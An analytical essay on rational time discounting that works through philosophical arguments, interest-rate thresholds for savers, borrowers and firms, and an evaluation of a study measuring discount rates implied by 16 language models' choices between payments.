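The philosophers argue that a date is only a position in time. Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that feelings next year should matter as much as feelings in the next minute, if one could be equally sure of them. John Rawls and Derek Parfit later made similar points. Greene adds in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* that a person who favours the near future chooses a life that is worse by their own standards. If two biscuits tomorrow would bring more pleasure than one today, and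 nothing else differs, a person who takes the one today gets less pleasure overall for no good reason.

One objection to equal concern for all times is that it demands too much saving. Ramsey calculated how much a community that lasts forever should save if it does not discount. In his illustration, a family with an income of 500 pounds should save about 300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. The economist Tjalling Koopmans noticed that someone who lives forever and never discounts could keep postponing a treat and never enjoy it. Greene concedes that a very slight preference for the near future might be justified in an endless life. Neither problem is very serious for a person with a finite life, who can also allow for the risk of dying before spending the savings.

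Another defence of discounting appeals to personal identity. Over decades, a person's memories, plans and character change, so there may be less of the present person around to enjoy a distant benefit. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers this roughly the best justification available, but argues that its standard version supports only a form of discounting that others could exploit. Even if the argument can be repaired, it gives little reason to discount a payment due in a year, because most people change little in that time.

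In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, the philosopher of science Craig Callender doubts that nearness in time can be separated from the other things that come with waiting. Waiting always brings ageing, a shorter remaining life and possible changes in taste, all of which can be good reasons to discount. A rule for people who face none of these might not apply to anyone. Greene replies that a bad reason remains bad when it comes with good ones. Someone who picks a fish and chip shop because it is cheap and because it is more likely to cause food poisoning still has one irrational reason. This is a good defence of the principle, but it makes the principle hard to apply, since we can rarely tell from a choice which reasons led to it.

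### Why economists ask for a constant rate

Many economists treat a person's degree of impatience as a matter of taste and ask only for time consistency. In their view, a person may discount well-being at 1 percent a year or at 50 percent a week, as long as the rate stays constant.

Samuelson did not defend this model as a rule of rationality, and Frederick and colleagues note that Koopmans, who derived it from a set of axioms in 1960, did not either. Callender traces the model's authority to a 1955 paper by Robert Strotz, which linked exponential discounting to time consistency. One reason consistency matters is that someone who predictably abandons plans can lose money to anyone who trades with them before and after each change of mind.

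Ramsey had already given a similar reason for a constant rate. If every generation discounted the next fifty years more steeply than later ones, people in 1928 would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but people in 2000 would use the higher rate and might overturn the earlier plan.

This position is weak because it rules out so little. Greene observes that a constant discounter who never sets an alarm to exercise may be just as lazy as an inconsistent one who sets it and ignores it. Greene also asks why one person must keep the same rate for life if different people may have different rates. The best reply is that people have to make plans that their later selves will carry out, and a plan that its maker can expect to abandon is a poor one. Cohen and colleagues add that a consistent person's plan can allow for events such as an unexpected medical bill, so spending more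 when the bill arrives does not break the plan.

### Callender's doubts about constancy

Callender argues that even a constant rate is not a general requirement of rationality. Part of the argument is that most experiments do not test what economists object to. It uses three conditions, which the economist Yoram Halevy set out in 2015:

- **Stationarity:** someone who prefers 100 dollars now to 110 in a week also prefers, when asked today, 100 dollars in a year to 110 in a year and a week.
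- **Time consistency:** someone who plans today to wait for the 110 dollars in a year and a week still chooses to wait when the year has passed.
- **Invariance:** someone who prefers 100 dollars now to 110 in a week would make the same choice if asked again in a year.

Any two of these conditions imply the third. In most experiments, researchers question people on only one date, so they can find failures of stationarity but cannot show that anyone has changed their mind. Someone who would take 100 dollars today rather than wait for a larger sum, but plans to wait if given the same choice next year, may do so.

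Callender cites a study in rural Nigeria by Janssens, Kramer and Swart that questioned people twice. It found that 43.4 percent broke time consistency, but only about half of those also broke stationarity. People who broke time consistency alone were more likely to be short of cash. Some had an unexpected fall in income, which is a good reason to change a plan. In Dean and Sautmann's model, too, a single reversal may reflect a household's finances rather than weak self-control.

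Callender also questions whether being open to exploitation makes someone irrational, since an exploiter would need to know when the person will change their mind and at what price. People's tastes and knowledge also change, so an earlier preference should not always override a later one. People whose lives are dangerous or insecure may do best to discount steeply at first and less steeply later.

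Defenders of the constant rate can reply that it still applies when little changes. Callender accepts this for cases such as setting an alarm for the next morning, but thinks such cases are rare. They may be more common in finance than he suggests. If a company expects two invoices to be paid next year and now values them differently, a change in taste or character usually can't explain why.

In *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, Callender derives stationarity from a strict form of the principle that dates do not matter in themselves, and then disputes the derivation. Greene had already objected to an earlier argument of this kind, on the grounds that the principle supports a discount rate of zero and is therefore an odd basis for permitting any constant rate.

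### What the positions imply for 106 dollars

A person who saves at 4 percent, borrows at 9 percent and currently spends the same amount every year might be offered a choice between 100 dollars now and 106 dollars in a year.

If Sidgwick and Ramsey are right, this person should wait. Someone with no pure time preference would gain by saving some of this year's income at 4 percent, and should accept any later offer above 104 dollars.

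On the economists' view, the person may have a pure time preference of 7 percent. Saving at 4 percent then pays too little and borrowing at 9 percent costs too much, so they are indifferent between 100 dollars now and 107 dollars later, and can sensibly take the 100 over any later offer below 107. With a pure time preference of 20 percent, they would borrow at 9 percent to spend more now, so they should still wait for any offer above 109 dollars, rather than only for offers above 120.

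Callender's view would also allow the person to take the 100 dollars today while planning to wait when a similar choice comes up in five years. Whether that plan is sensible would depend on what they expect to change.

The philosophical dispute therefore affects this person's choice only when the later offer is between 104 and 109 dollars. It does not affect the unemployed person's choice, because the 50 percent rate came from need and involved no pure time preference. A critic who calls a model irrational for switching at 107 dollars has to defend a position on pure time preference, but a critic who objects to a switch at 115 dollars only has to show that the principal can borrow at 9 percent and that the other conditions for arbitrage hold.

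### Criticisms that do not depend on the dispute

Contradictory choices made at the same time are a mistake on every view. In Mali, 10 to 14 percent of participants switched back and forth within a single list of choices. Someone who chooses 150 francs now over 300 next week, but 300 next week over 200 now, is not following any discount rate. Callender's defence of changing preferences does not cover these choices, because the participants' preferences had no time to change.

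Reversals over time are harder to judge, but they are clearly a fault in an agent when they cost the principal money for no reason. Suppose a model pays 20 cents to exchange $100 due in five years for $105 due in six, then five years later pays another 20 cents to reverse the exchange. If the principal's circumstances and wishes haven't changed, the principal has lost 40 cents for no benefit.

If the conditions for arbitrage hold, it is also a mistake to turn down a larger sum that the principal could have used at either date, however patient or impatient the principal is.

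A model can also fail by ignoring what its principal has asked for. If a business owner says that wages are due on Friday and cash must come first, a model that waits for 106 dollars next year has failed the owner. A philosopher who rejects all pure time preference might object that some such wishes are irrational. The model can raise that objection with the owner, but the objection does not justify silently substituting its own discount rate.

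## Working out the rational range for a given decision

The first step is to settle whose money is at stake, because the same published interest rates give different rational ranges for a saver, a debtor and a company. A business owner who tells a model to put Friday's wages first has made this clear, but many prompts leave it out. The next steps are to fix the date and currency, match the interest rate to the delay, find the rates available to that person or company, and adjust for tax, effort and the chance that the money never arrives.

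### Whose money it is

When a model chooses for a named user, its choice should be judged by that user's interest, given their savings, debts, needs and stated wishes. On 19 November 2026, one-year US Treasury securities, which are loans to the federal government, yielded 4.62 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026). A user with savings in Treasuries should give up 100 dollars now for any amount above 104.62 dollars in a year.

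For a user with an unpaid credit card balance and no cheaper way to borrow, the threshold is the card's interest rate. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Credit* (2026) puts the average rate on card accounts that incur interest at 22.36 percent in August 2026. At that rate, the user should give up 100 dollars now only for more than 122.36 dollars in a year.

For a firm, the usual standard is its cost of capital, the average return it must pay lenders and shareholders for their money. This rate can be too high for a decision about an ordinary bill, because shareholders expect a high return for the risk of the whole business, and a payment due in three weeks carries little of that risk. It is better to compare the choice with what the firm would otherwise do with the cash over those weeks.

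Suppose a supplier will accept 98 dollars today instead of 100 dollars in 20 days. Paying early earns 2.04 percent in 20 days, or 44.6 percent a year. The US prime rate, which banks use as a base for pricing short-term business loans, was 7 percent in November 2026. A firm that can borrow near that rate should pay early, even if its shareholders expect a 12 percent return.

Borrowing rates differ as much among firms as among households. In a February 1983 survey printed in the Federal Reserve Bulletin (1983), banks charged an average of 14.44 percent on short-term business loans under 25,000 dollars and 9.81 percent on loans of a million dollars or more. If those rates held for a year, a firm choosing between 100 dollars now and 112 dollars in a year should have waited if it borrowed at the large-loan rate and taken the 100 dollars if it borrowed at the small-loan rate.

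Researchers also ask models to answer as a particular person would, for instance to predict survey responses. The model should then be judged on how accurately it reproduces that person's answers, and interest rates matter only to the extent that they affect those answers. For example, a model imitating Coller and Williams's uninformed participants should switch at 120 to 125 dollars, even if that would be poor financial advice.

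Checking such a prediction requires the person's own answers to similar questions, because their other behaviour is a poor guide. Cohen and colleagues report that measures of time preference almost always explain less than 5 percent of the variation between people in economic behaviour that involves trade-offs between the present and the future.

An experimenter may also want to know what the model itself prefers. In ordinary tests, a model has no bank account or loan and consumes nothing, so it has no saving or borrowing rate and no use for 100 dollars on either date. If a test gives an AI agent a real budget, the money still belongs to whoever funded it, so the funder's rates apply.

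The discount factor used in some AI training does not fill this gap. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, programmers usually give the reward at each later step less weight than the one before. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, observe that researchers mostly choose this factor for computational convenience. A factor of 0.99 discounts rewards by about 1 percent per step, but a step might be a move in a game or a word of text, so the factor implies no annual rate for dollars.

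### Prompts that name nobody

If a model is asked only whether it prefers 100 dollars today or 106 dollars in a year, there is no basis for judging whether its answer is rational. The prompt doesn't include a saving rate, a borrowing rate or any need for cash, and it doesn't specify whether the model should advise someone, imitate someone or answer for itself. A critic who calls the answer irrational has made unstated assumptions about whose decision it is and what their finances are.

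In a real conversation, the model could ask about the user's savings and debts, or say that waiting is better if the savings earn less than 6 percent and no debt charges more than that. Either reply would be better than picking an option, but experiments that force a choice between two options rule out both.

A model that assumes a typical user can use a threshold that suits neither the Treasury saver nor the cardholder. The midpoint between their thresholds is 113.49 dollars. A model that switched there would turn down 112 dollars for the saver, who would end the year 7.38 dollars worse off, and accept 115 dollars for the cardholder, who would lose 7.36 dollars.

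An experimenter can still check whether an answer would suit any plausible principal. In the United States in late 2026, switching at any amount from about 105 to 122 dollars would suit some ordinary saver or borrower. Switching at 200 dollars would suit only someone with an urgent need and almost no credit, such as the unemployed person in the previous section whose spending had fallen to 7,500 dollars. A model that gives that answer to a prompt with no sign of hardship has probably guessed poorly about the user, which is a less serious fault than being irrational.

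### Date, currency and delay

Interest rates depend on the currency as well as the date. Continuum Economics reported that Türkiye's central bank cut its policy rate, the rate it uses to steer other interest rates, to 38 percent in December 2025. *Swiss Bond Yield Near One-Month High* (Caser, 2026) gives Switzerland's policy rate as zero. Someone offered either 100 now or 106 in a year should generally take the money now if it is in Turkish lira and wait if it is in Swiss francs.

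The currency of the payment matters more than where the principal lives. A resident of Istanbul who can hold dollars should judge a choice between two dollar payments at dollar rates. Changing the 100 dollars into lira, earning 38 percent and changing the money back would beat a dollar investment at 4.62 percent only if the lira lost less than 24 percent of its dollar value over the year. Someone might sensibly make that bet, but the arbitrage argument applies only to returns the principal can count on.

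The interest rate should also cover the same period as the delay. On 19 November 2026, US Treasury yields were 4.20 percent for one month, 4.42 percent for six months, 4.62 percent for one year and 4.86 percent for five years. If those yields compound yearly, 100 dollars saved for five years grows to 126.78 dollars. Using the one-month yield gives 122.84 dollars, so a model that relied on it would accept an offer of 124 dollars in five years over 100 dollars now, and end up with nearly 3 dollars less than if it had saved the 100. The central bank's rate is an even worse match, because it applies to overnight loans.

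### The rates open to the principal

A published yield is useful only if the principal can get it. Many American savers earn far less than the Treasury yield. Some use one-year certificates of deposit, which are bank deposits that the saver agrees not to withdraw for a year. These paid an average of 1.61 percent in January 2026, according to YCharts' *US 1-Year CD Rate* (2026), which uses figures from the federal deposit insurer. One-year Treasuries averaged 3.54 percent the month before.

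The amount of money determines which of the two is the lower limit. On 100 dollars, the gap is 1.93 dollars a year, which may not be worth the trouble of buying a Treasury security, but on 100,000 dollars it is 1,930 dollars a year.

For borrowing, the relevant rate is the lowest one the principal can get. In August 2026, US banks charged an average of 11.90 percent on a two-year personal loan. A five-year loan for a new car cost 7.54 percent, because the lender can repossess the car. Someone about to buy a car with cash could take the car loan instead and keep the cash for other spending. That option lowers the upper limit for a one-year choice from about 112 dollars to about 108, provided the lender allows early repayment without a fee.

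Lenders' quoted rates also need a small correction, because a US loan's annual percentage rate leaves out compounding within the year. If the lender adds interest monthly, a quoted rate of 11.90 percent comes to 12.57 percent over the year.

### Counting inflation once

For choices between dated sums of money, nominal rates are almost always the right ones to use. Suppose a principal in November 2026 can either have 106 dollars in a year, or take 100 dollars now and save it for a year to get 104.62. Both amounts arrive on the same day, so 106 dollars will buy more than 104.62 whatever happens to prices in the meantime.

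Subtracting inflation from the later payment and then discounting it at a nominal rate counts inflation twice, because nominal rates already include compensation for expected inflation. On 19 November 2026, ordinary five-year Treasuries yielded 4.86 percent, while inflation-indexed ones, whose payments rise with consumer prices, yielded 2.64 percent. The difference of 2.22 percentage points is roughly the inflation that investors expect, though it also reflects smaller effects such as the extra yield they require for uncertainty about inflation.

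If prices rise at the rate that makes these two investments equal, about 2.16 percent a year, two methods give the same answer:

- **All nominal:** 100 dollars saved at 4.86 percent becomes 126.78 dollars in five years.
- **All real:** 126.78 dollars in five years will buy what 113.92 dollars buys today, and 100 dollars growing at 2.64 percent also comes to 113.92.

Someone who mixes the methods cuts 126.78 dollars to 113.92 for inflation, then discounts that at 4.86 percent and gets 89.85. Waiting then looks like a loss of about 10 dollars when it is an even trade. A model that reasoned this way would require at least 141.10 dollars to wait, and would turn down good offers of 130 and 140.

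It is easy to count inflation twice because some lists of reasons to discount include it. Tannira and Bettencourt propose one rule for many fields, which is to wait as long as the reward is growing faster than the discount rate. They trace discount rates to impatience, the risk of never collecting the reward, and changes in the standard that gives the reward its value, such as inflation. Someone building a rate from these parts needs to include inflation, but a nominal market rate already includes it.

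Real rates are the right comparison when the payment is indexed to prices. If a pension fund offers a later payment that will rise with the consumer price index, the saver should compare its growth before indexing with the real rate of 2.64 percent.

Inflation can also set the saving rate where banks pay little. Suppose a household's bank pays 10 percent a year, while the price of the bricks it needs for a new room rises 35 percent a year. Every 100 lira spent on bricks today saves the household 135 lira next year, ignoring storage costs. It should therefore choose 100 lira today over 120 lira in a year, even though the bank would turn the 100 lira into only 110. The 35 percent is a nominal return, so inflation should not be subtracted from it.

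### Tax, effort and the risk of non-payment

Suppose an American user in November 2026 can save at 4.62 percent, can borrow at 11.90 percent, and must choose between 1,000 dollars now and a larger sum in a year. Neither sum is taxable. The user pays 24 percent tax on any interest earned and cannot deduct the interest on a personal loan. Reminding the payer will take 10 dollars' worth of the user's time next year. There is a 2 percent chance that the payer never pays, whatever the user does. The table applies these facts one after another.

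| Step | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Published rates | 1,046.20 | 1,119.00 |
| After tax on interest earned | 1,035.11 | 1,119.00 |
| After adding 10 dollars of effort | 1,045.11 | 1,129.00 |
| After dividing by the 98 percent chance of payment | 1,066.44 | 1,152.04 |

The published rates suggest a range of 4.6 to 11.9 percent, while the adjusted range is 6.6 to 15.2 percent. A model that switched at 1,060 dollars would be within the published range but would accept too little for this user. A model that switched at 1,150 dollars would seem too impatient under the published range but would be within the adjusted one.

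The effect of tax depends on how the payments are taxed. If the extra dollars in the later payment are taxed as interest, like the interest on savings, tax reduces the gain from waiting and the gain from saving by the same proportion, and the lower limit before allowing for effort and risk returns to 1,046.20. If both payments are wages taxed at 24 percent, the limit is 1,035.11, as in the table.

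A change in the user's tax rate can matter more than the interest rate. Suppose the payments are wages, and the user's tax rate will fall from 24 to 12 percent next year because they are retiring. Taking 1,000 dollars now leaves 760 after tax, which grows to 790.90 by next year after tax on the interest. A payment of 898.75 dollars next year would leave the same amount. The user should therefore wait for 900 dollars rather than take 1,000 now, though most experiments would record that choice as an obvious error.

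The adjustment for non-payment is smaller if a payer who defaults still pays part of the money. If that part is 40 percent, a 2 percent chance of default makes the expected payment 1.2 percent less than the amount promised, and the lower limit in the table falls from 1,066.44 to 1,057.80.

When the payer is a company, bond yields can help estimate the risk. In 1981, long-term bonds of the safest American companies yielded 14.17 percent and those of medium-grade companies 16.04 percent, according to the Federal Reserve Bulletin. The gap of 1.87 percentage points overstates the average loss from default, since investors also want to be paid for bearing uncertainty. A principal who dislikes uncertainty as much as these investors do might still add the whole gap to the discount rate.

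The chance that the principal will die before the payment arrives usually matters much less. Tannira and Bettencourt note that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than researchers observe.

Slower growth in a reward has the same effect on choices as faster discounting. A model that treats payment as uncertain will therefore make the same choices as one that discounts faster. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can state that payment is certain, or separately ask the model to estimate the probability of payment.

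The effort of collecting a later payment raises the implied interest rate most when the delay is short. At 4.62 percent a year, 100 dollars earns about 9 cents in a week. If remembering and collecting a payment next week takes effort worth one dollar, it is rational to require an extra dollar for waiting, which by itself implies an annual rate of 68 percent, compounded weekly. Very high rates in experiments with delays of days or weeks may therefore reflect only a dislike of this effort.

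### The range in six settings

The following table shows how far interest rates alone move the range, leaving out tax, risk and effort. The lower limits are one-year government yields, and the upper limits are quoted consumer loan rates. The American yields for 1981, 2021 and 2023 are annual averages from *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 1-Year Constant Maturity* (FRED, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026).

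The last two columns show the verdicts for a model that always switches at 106 and one that always switches at 118. "Too low" means the model accepts later payments smaller than the principal could get by saving. "Too high" means it turns down payments the principal could profitably borrow against.

| Setting | One-year government yield | Consumer loan rate | Range for 100 in a year | Switching at 106 | Switching at 118 |
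|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1981 | 14.80% | 21.68% | 114.80 to 121.68 | Too low | In range |
| United States, 2021 | 0.10% | 9.38% | 100.10 to 109.38 | In range | Too high |
| United States, 2023 | 5.08% | 11.87% | 105.08 to 111.87 | In range | Too high |
| United States, November 2026 | 4.62% | 11.90% (August) | 104.62 to 111.90 | In range | Too high |
| Switzerland, October 2025 | −0.12% | Varies by borrower | 100 upwards | In range unless loans cost under 6% | In range unless loans cost under 18% |
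| Türkiye, December 2025 | 38% (policy rate) | Varies by borrower | 138 upwards | Too low | Too low |

A model that always switches at 106 dollars passes in the three recent American rows and fails in 1981. An American who followed it in 1981 and accepted 107 dollars would have ended the year with 7.80 dollars less than if they had taken the 100 dollars and bought a Treasury security. The opposite error costs about as much. An American who followed the other model in 2021 and turned down 117 dollars could instead have accepted it, borrowed 100 dollars from a bank, repaid 109.38 dollars and kept 7.62 dollars.

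The year 1981 was extreme, but 106 dollars was also too little in other years. One-year Treasuries averaged more than 6 percent in 20 of the 64 years from 1962 to 2025, most recently in 2000.

The American loan rates from 2021 onwards are for two-year personal loans at banks, but the 1981 figure is the average of four quarterly rates on personal loans from finance companies, taken from the Federal Reserve's *Finance Rates and Other Terms on Selected Types of Consumer Installment Credit* (1982). Infoplease's *Consumer Credit Outstanding and Finance Rates, 1980 to 2000* gives 15.48 percent for a two-year bank loan in 1980, when finance companies charged about 21 percent. Switching at 118 dollars in 1981 was therefore defensible for someone who depended on a finance company, but perhaps not for a bank customer with good credit.

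The Swiss yield comes from CEIC Data's *Switzerland Short Term Government Bond Yield*. It is negative, but the lower limit is still 100 francs because anyone can keep 100 francs in cash until next year. Swiss yields stayed near zero in 2026. At an April auction, the government sold bonds due in 2030 at a yield of 0.145 percent, according to the Swiss Federal Finance Administration's *Issue result for Confederation bonds* (2026). The rational range also depends on the date. In January 1990 the Swiss one-year yield reached 9.09 percent, so 106 francs would have been too little in Switzerland as well.

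The Turkish row uses the central bank's policy rate in place of a one-year yield. The true yield would be lower if investors expected further cuts, but 118 lira could enter the range only if the yield fell below 18 percent. The upper limit depends on the rate on the principal's own loan, which Turkish lenders often quote by the month. The Hürriyet Daily News' *Central Bank lowers maximum credit card interest rates* explains that the central bank also caps credit card rates as monthly figures. A loan at 4 percent a month costs 60.1 percent over a year, which would put the upper limit at 160.10 lira.

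### Which date applies when the model is not told

If a real person will act on the answer, the relevant interest rates are those on the day the model is used, because that is when the person can save or borrow. Rates can change considerably between a model's training and its use. The one-year Treasury yield averaged 3.54 percent in December 2025 and about a percentage point more in November 2026, according to FRED's monthly data. A Treasury saver choosing between 100 dollars now and 104 dollars in a year should have waited in December 2025 but taken the 100 dollars in November 2026.

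A model whose training data ended in December 2025 might therefore give outdated advice in November 2026. That advice would cost a company 62 cents for every 100 dollars it entrusts to the model, or 6,200 dollars on a million.

Whether the model is at fault for that loss depends on what information it had and how it was allowed to answer. If the prompt includes the date, or the model can look up current rates, ignoring them is a clear error. A model with neither can still infer that it is probably running some months after its training ended, state the interest rate it has assumed, and let the user correct it. A forced choice prevents it from stating that assumption. An experimenter who withholds the date and allows only two answers can therefore measure how much money the model's guess loses, but cannot fairly call the model careless.

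The interest rates in a model's training data are a fair standard only for judging whether it reasoned well from what it knew. Training text comes from many years with very different rates. One-year Treasuries averaged under 1 percent in ten of the thirteen years from 2009 to 2021, while their average from 1962 to 2025 was about 4.9 percent. A model that learned mainly from financial advice written in the 2010s might treat 102 dollars in a year as a generous offer. This would explain its answer but would not make it any better for a user in 2026.

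When a model imitates someone, the rational range depends on interest rates at the time that person was choosing. A model accurately imitating an American saver in 1981 who followed interest rates should decline to wait for 106 dollars, even if the experiment takes place in 2026.

A hypothetical question that specifies neither a principal nor a date has no binding date. An experimenter can't solve this by finding an answer that is right in every year, because the American ranges for 1981 and 2021 do not overlap. The ranges for 2021, 2023 and November 2026 do overlap, between 105.08 and 109.38 dollars, so a model that switched at 107 dollars would pass in all three, provided its principal borrowed at bank rates. For a principal who has ample savings in Treasuries and no need to borrow, the threshold was 100.10 dollars in 2021 and 105.08 dollars in 2023, so no single answer would be right in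 both years.

Experimenters can remove most of this uncertainty by putting a date, a country and a principal in the prompt. Testing whether the model then responds correctly to a change in rates requires a separate experiment. If a published test left these details out, readers need to know at least the date it was run. A researcher who tested a model acting for a bank borrower in 2021 could fairly have called switching at 110 dollars too impatient, but the same answer in November 2026 would be within the rational range.

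## Measuring the discount rate implied by a model's choices

To check whether a model's discount rate falls in a rational range, an experimenter can offer it a sooner payment against each of many later ones and see where it switches to the later payment. Researchers have also scored models' answers to a questionnaire written for people, and inferred discount rates from the savings plans that models recommend. These methods give very different estimates of how patient models are, partly because each can detect only certain rates.

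### Wording and offers

Fish and colleagues had models choose for a user between $100 now and a wide range of later payments. The model had to explain its reasoning and then answer A or B. The prompt didn't give a date, a country or any information about the user's finances, so the results show only what a model does by default.

The table lists the offers. The last column, calculated from the amounts, uses continuous compounding, as Fish and colleagues do.

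| Delay | Later payments offered | Step | Number of offers | Annual rates covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100.10 to 105.00 | 0.10 | 50 | 1.2% to 58.5% |
| 6 months | 100.50 to 115.00 | 0.50 | 30 | 1.0% to 28.0% |
| 1 year | 101 to 120 | 1.00 | 20 | 1.0% to 18.2% |
| 5 years | 111 to 250 | 1.00 | 140 | 2.1% to 18.3% |

No experiment can measure a discount rate outside the range its offers cover. A model willing to wait five years for 105 dollars would accept all 140 of the five-year offers, which would show only that its rate is below 2.1 percent.

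The size of the steps between offers also limits precision. With a one-month delay, an extra ten cents raises the annual rate by 1.2 percentage points. With a five-year delay, an extra dollar on an offer of $130 raises it by only about 0.15 points.

### Repeating the question and swapping the options

Fish and colleagues ran each offer 20 times, collecting 4,800 answers per model. A language model normally picks each word at random from the likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Fish and colleagues set it to 1 wherever the model allowed. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so 20 runs provide little more information than one.

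*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* shows why it matters that Fish and colleagues swapped the options in half the runs. In its experiment, models chose between 20,000 dollars in six months and 100,000 to 500,000 dollars in ten years. When the prompt set no deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the larger sum every time if it came second, but only 23 percent of the time if it came first. The model was mostly picking whichever option came second, although the average of 62 percent looks like a mild preference for waiting. Claude Opus 4.7 preferred the larger sum in either order, choosing it 96 and 92 percent of the time. Swapping the options stops the order from favouring one answer overall, but an experimenter has to report the two orders separately to show how much the order mattered.

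### Fitting a rate

In the earlier example, a model waits a year for 104 dollars in 2 of 20 runs, for 106 in 10 and for 108 in 19. We can add that it waits for 105 dollars in 5 runs and for 107 in 16, never for 103 or less, and always for 109 or more. A model that applied one exact rate would switch from never waiting to always waiting at a single payment, so its choices would form a step on a graph.

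Fish and colleagues look for the step closest to the model's actual choices. They try every rate from 0 to 20 percent, a tenth of a point at a time, and measure the area between the step and the curve of actual choices. They call the closest rate the litmus score. A reliability score shows how good the fit is:

reliability = 1 − (area between the two curves) / (range of payments offered)

In the example, the closest step is at about 106 dollars, which implies a rate of 5.8 percent, or 6.0 percent with yearly compounding. The area between the curves is 1.1 and the offers span 19 dollars, so the reliability score is 0.94.

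To get one rate for all four delays, Fish and colleagues average the four reliability scores at each candidate rate and choose the rate with the highest average. This gives the one-month answers the least influence, because raising the candidate rate by one percentage point moves the step by about 2 percent of the range of offers at one month, but by about 5 percent at one year or five years. The overall rate can therefore fail to reflect that a model is very impatient over a month.

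### What the reliability score leaves out

Rates close to the best-fitting one can also have high reliability scores, so the score isn't a margin of error. In the example, a rate of 6.8 percent would still score 0.93.

The score also depends on how many easy offers the experiment includes. Suppose a model chooses at random for every one-month offer up to 101 dollars and always waits when offered more. The offers it chooses randomly on span annual rates from about 1 to 12 percent, which includes most ordinary interest rates. The model would still score 0.90, because most of the offers are above 101 dollars. Fish and colleagues would also assign it a rate of about 6 percent, because they take the middle value when several rates fit equally well. Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus both scored 0.90 at one month. They may have been far more consistent than this hypothetical model on offers up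 to 101 dollars, but we can't tell from the score alone.

In the extreme case, a model always picks whichever option is listed first. It then appears to wait half the time for every offer, because the order is swapped in half the runs. All rates fit equally badly, so the procedure would report 10 percent, the middle of the rates it tries. Only the reliability score of 0.50 would show that the figure is meaningless.

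To estimate the margin of error, an experimenter can draw 20 answers at random from the 20 at each offer, allowing repeats, then fit the rate again. After repeating this a thousand times, the experimenter reports the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the fitted rates. In the example, the interval would run from roughly 5.3 to 6.3 percent.

Fish and colleagues' tables give no such intervals. Testing four delays should narrow the intervals, but differences of a tenth or two between models are still too small to rank them. The intervals would also cover only chance variation between runs, and different wording could move the rate further.

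### The rates of 16 models

The table gives the rates that Fish and colleagues found for 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. The rates are compounded continuously, so 11.4 percent in the table equals 12.1 percent compounded yearly.

| Model | All delays | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Reliability, all delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 0.95 |
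| o4-mini | 3.9% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 4.8% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 0.95 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 6.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 0.82 |
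| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 8.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 0.91 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 12.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 0.75 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 8.4% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 8.5% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.84 |
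| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 0.80 |

Fourteen of the 16 overall rates are between 3.8 and 7.5 percent. For a one-year delay, the payment at which the models switch ranges from 103.36 dollars (GPT-4.1) to 112.75 dollars (Gemini 3 Pro Preview). Each of these payments would suit some ordinary American user, such as a saver with a low-interest bank deposit or someone with credit card debt. If the models gave the same answers in November 2026, four of them (GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, o4-mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) would accept slightly too little for a user who could earn 4.62 percent in Treasuries.

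Gemini 3 Pro Preview's one-month rate is 24.8 percent, more than twice its overall rate, which shows how little the one-month delay counts toward it. The one-month rate is also above the 20 percent limit that Fish and colleagues give for their search, so they must have tried higher rates when fitting each delay separately.

Newer models tended to choose more consistently, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro had an overall reliability score below 0.80. A model with a good overall score can still score poorly at a particular delay. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored only 0.68 at five years, so its 6.9 percent discount rate at that delay is a poor summary of its choices.

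A model's release date is a poor predictor of its discount rate. The rate more than doubled from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but fell from 11.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. Models released since then have to be measured separately.

Comparisons between different companies' models also need care, because Fish and colleagues used each company's default reasoning settings. The Claude models from Claude 4 Sonnet onward ran with extended reasoning off, while GPT-5 reasoned at a medium setting. A bank or broker that uses different settings should repeat the test under those settings.

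### Changing the user's name

A small change in wording can sometimes change a model's answers a great deal. To test for this, Fish and colleagues added a user's name to the prompt and tried 36 names on six of the models. The names came from Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2004 study of hiring discrimination. Nine were typical of white women, nine of white men, nine of African-American women and nine of African-American men.

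The names made little difference. Which model was answering explained 97.9 percent of the variation in rates, and the name had no significant effect.

Fish and colleagues give the delay in this test as one month in their description of the design and as one year in their results. One year is almost certainly right, because the 12.0 percent rate they report for Gemini 3 Pro Preview without a name matches its one-year rate in the table, while its one-month rate was 24.8 percent.

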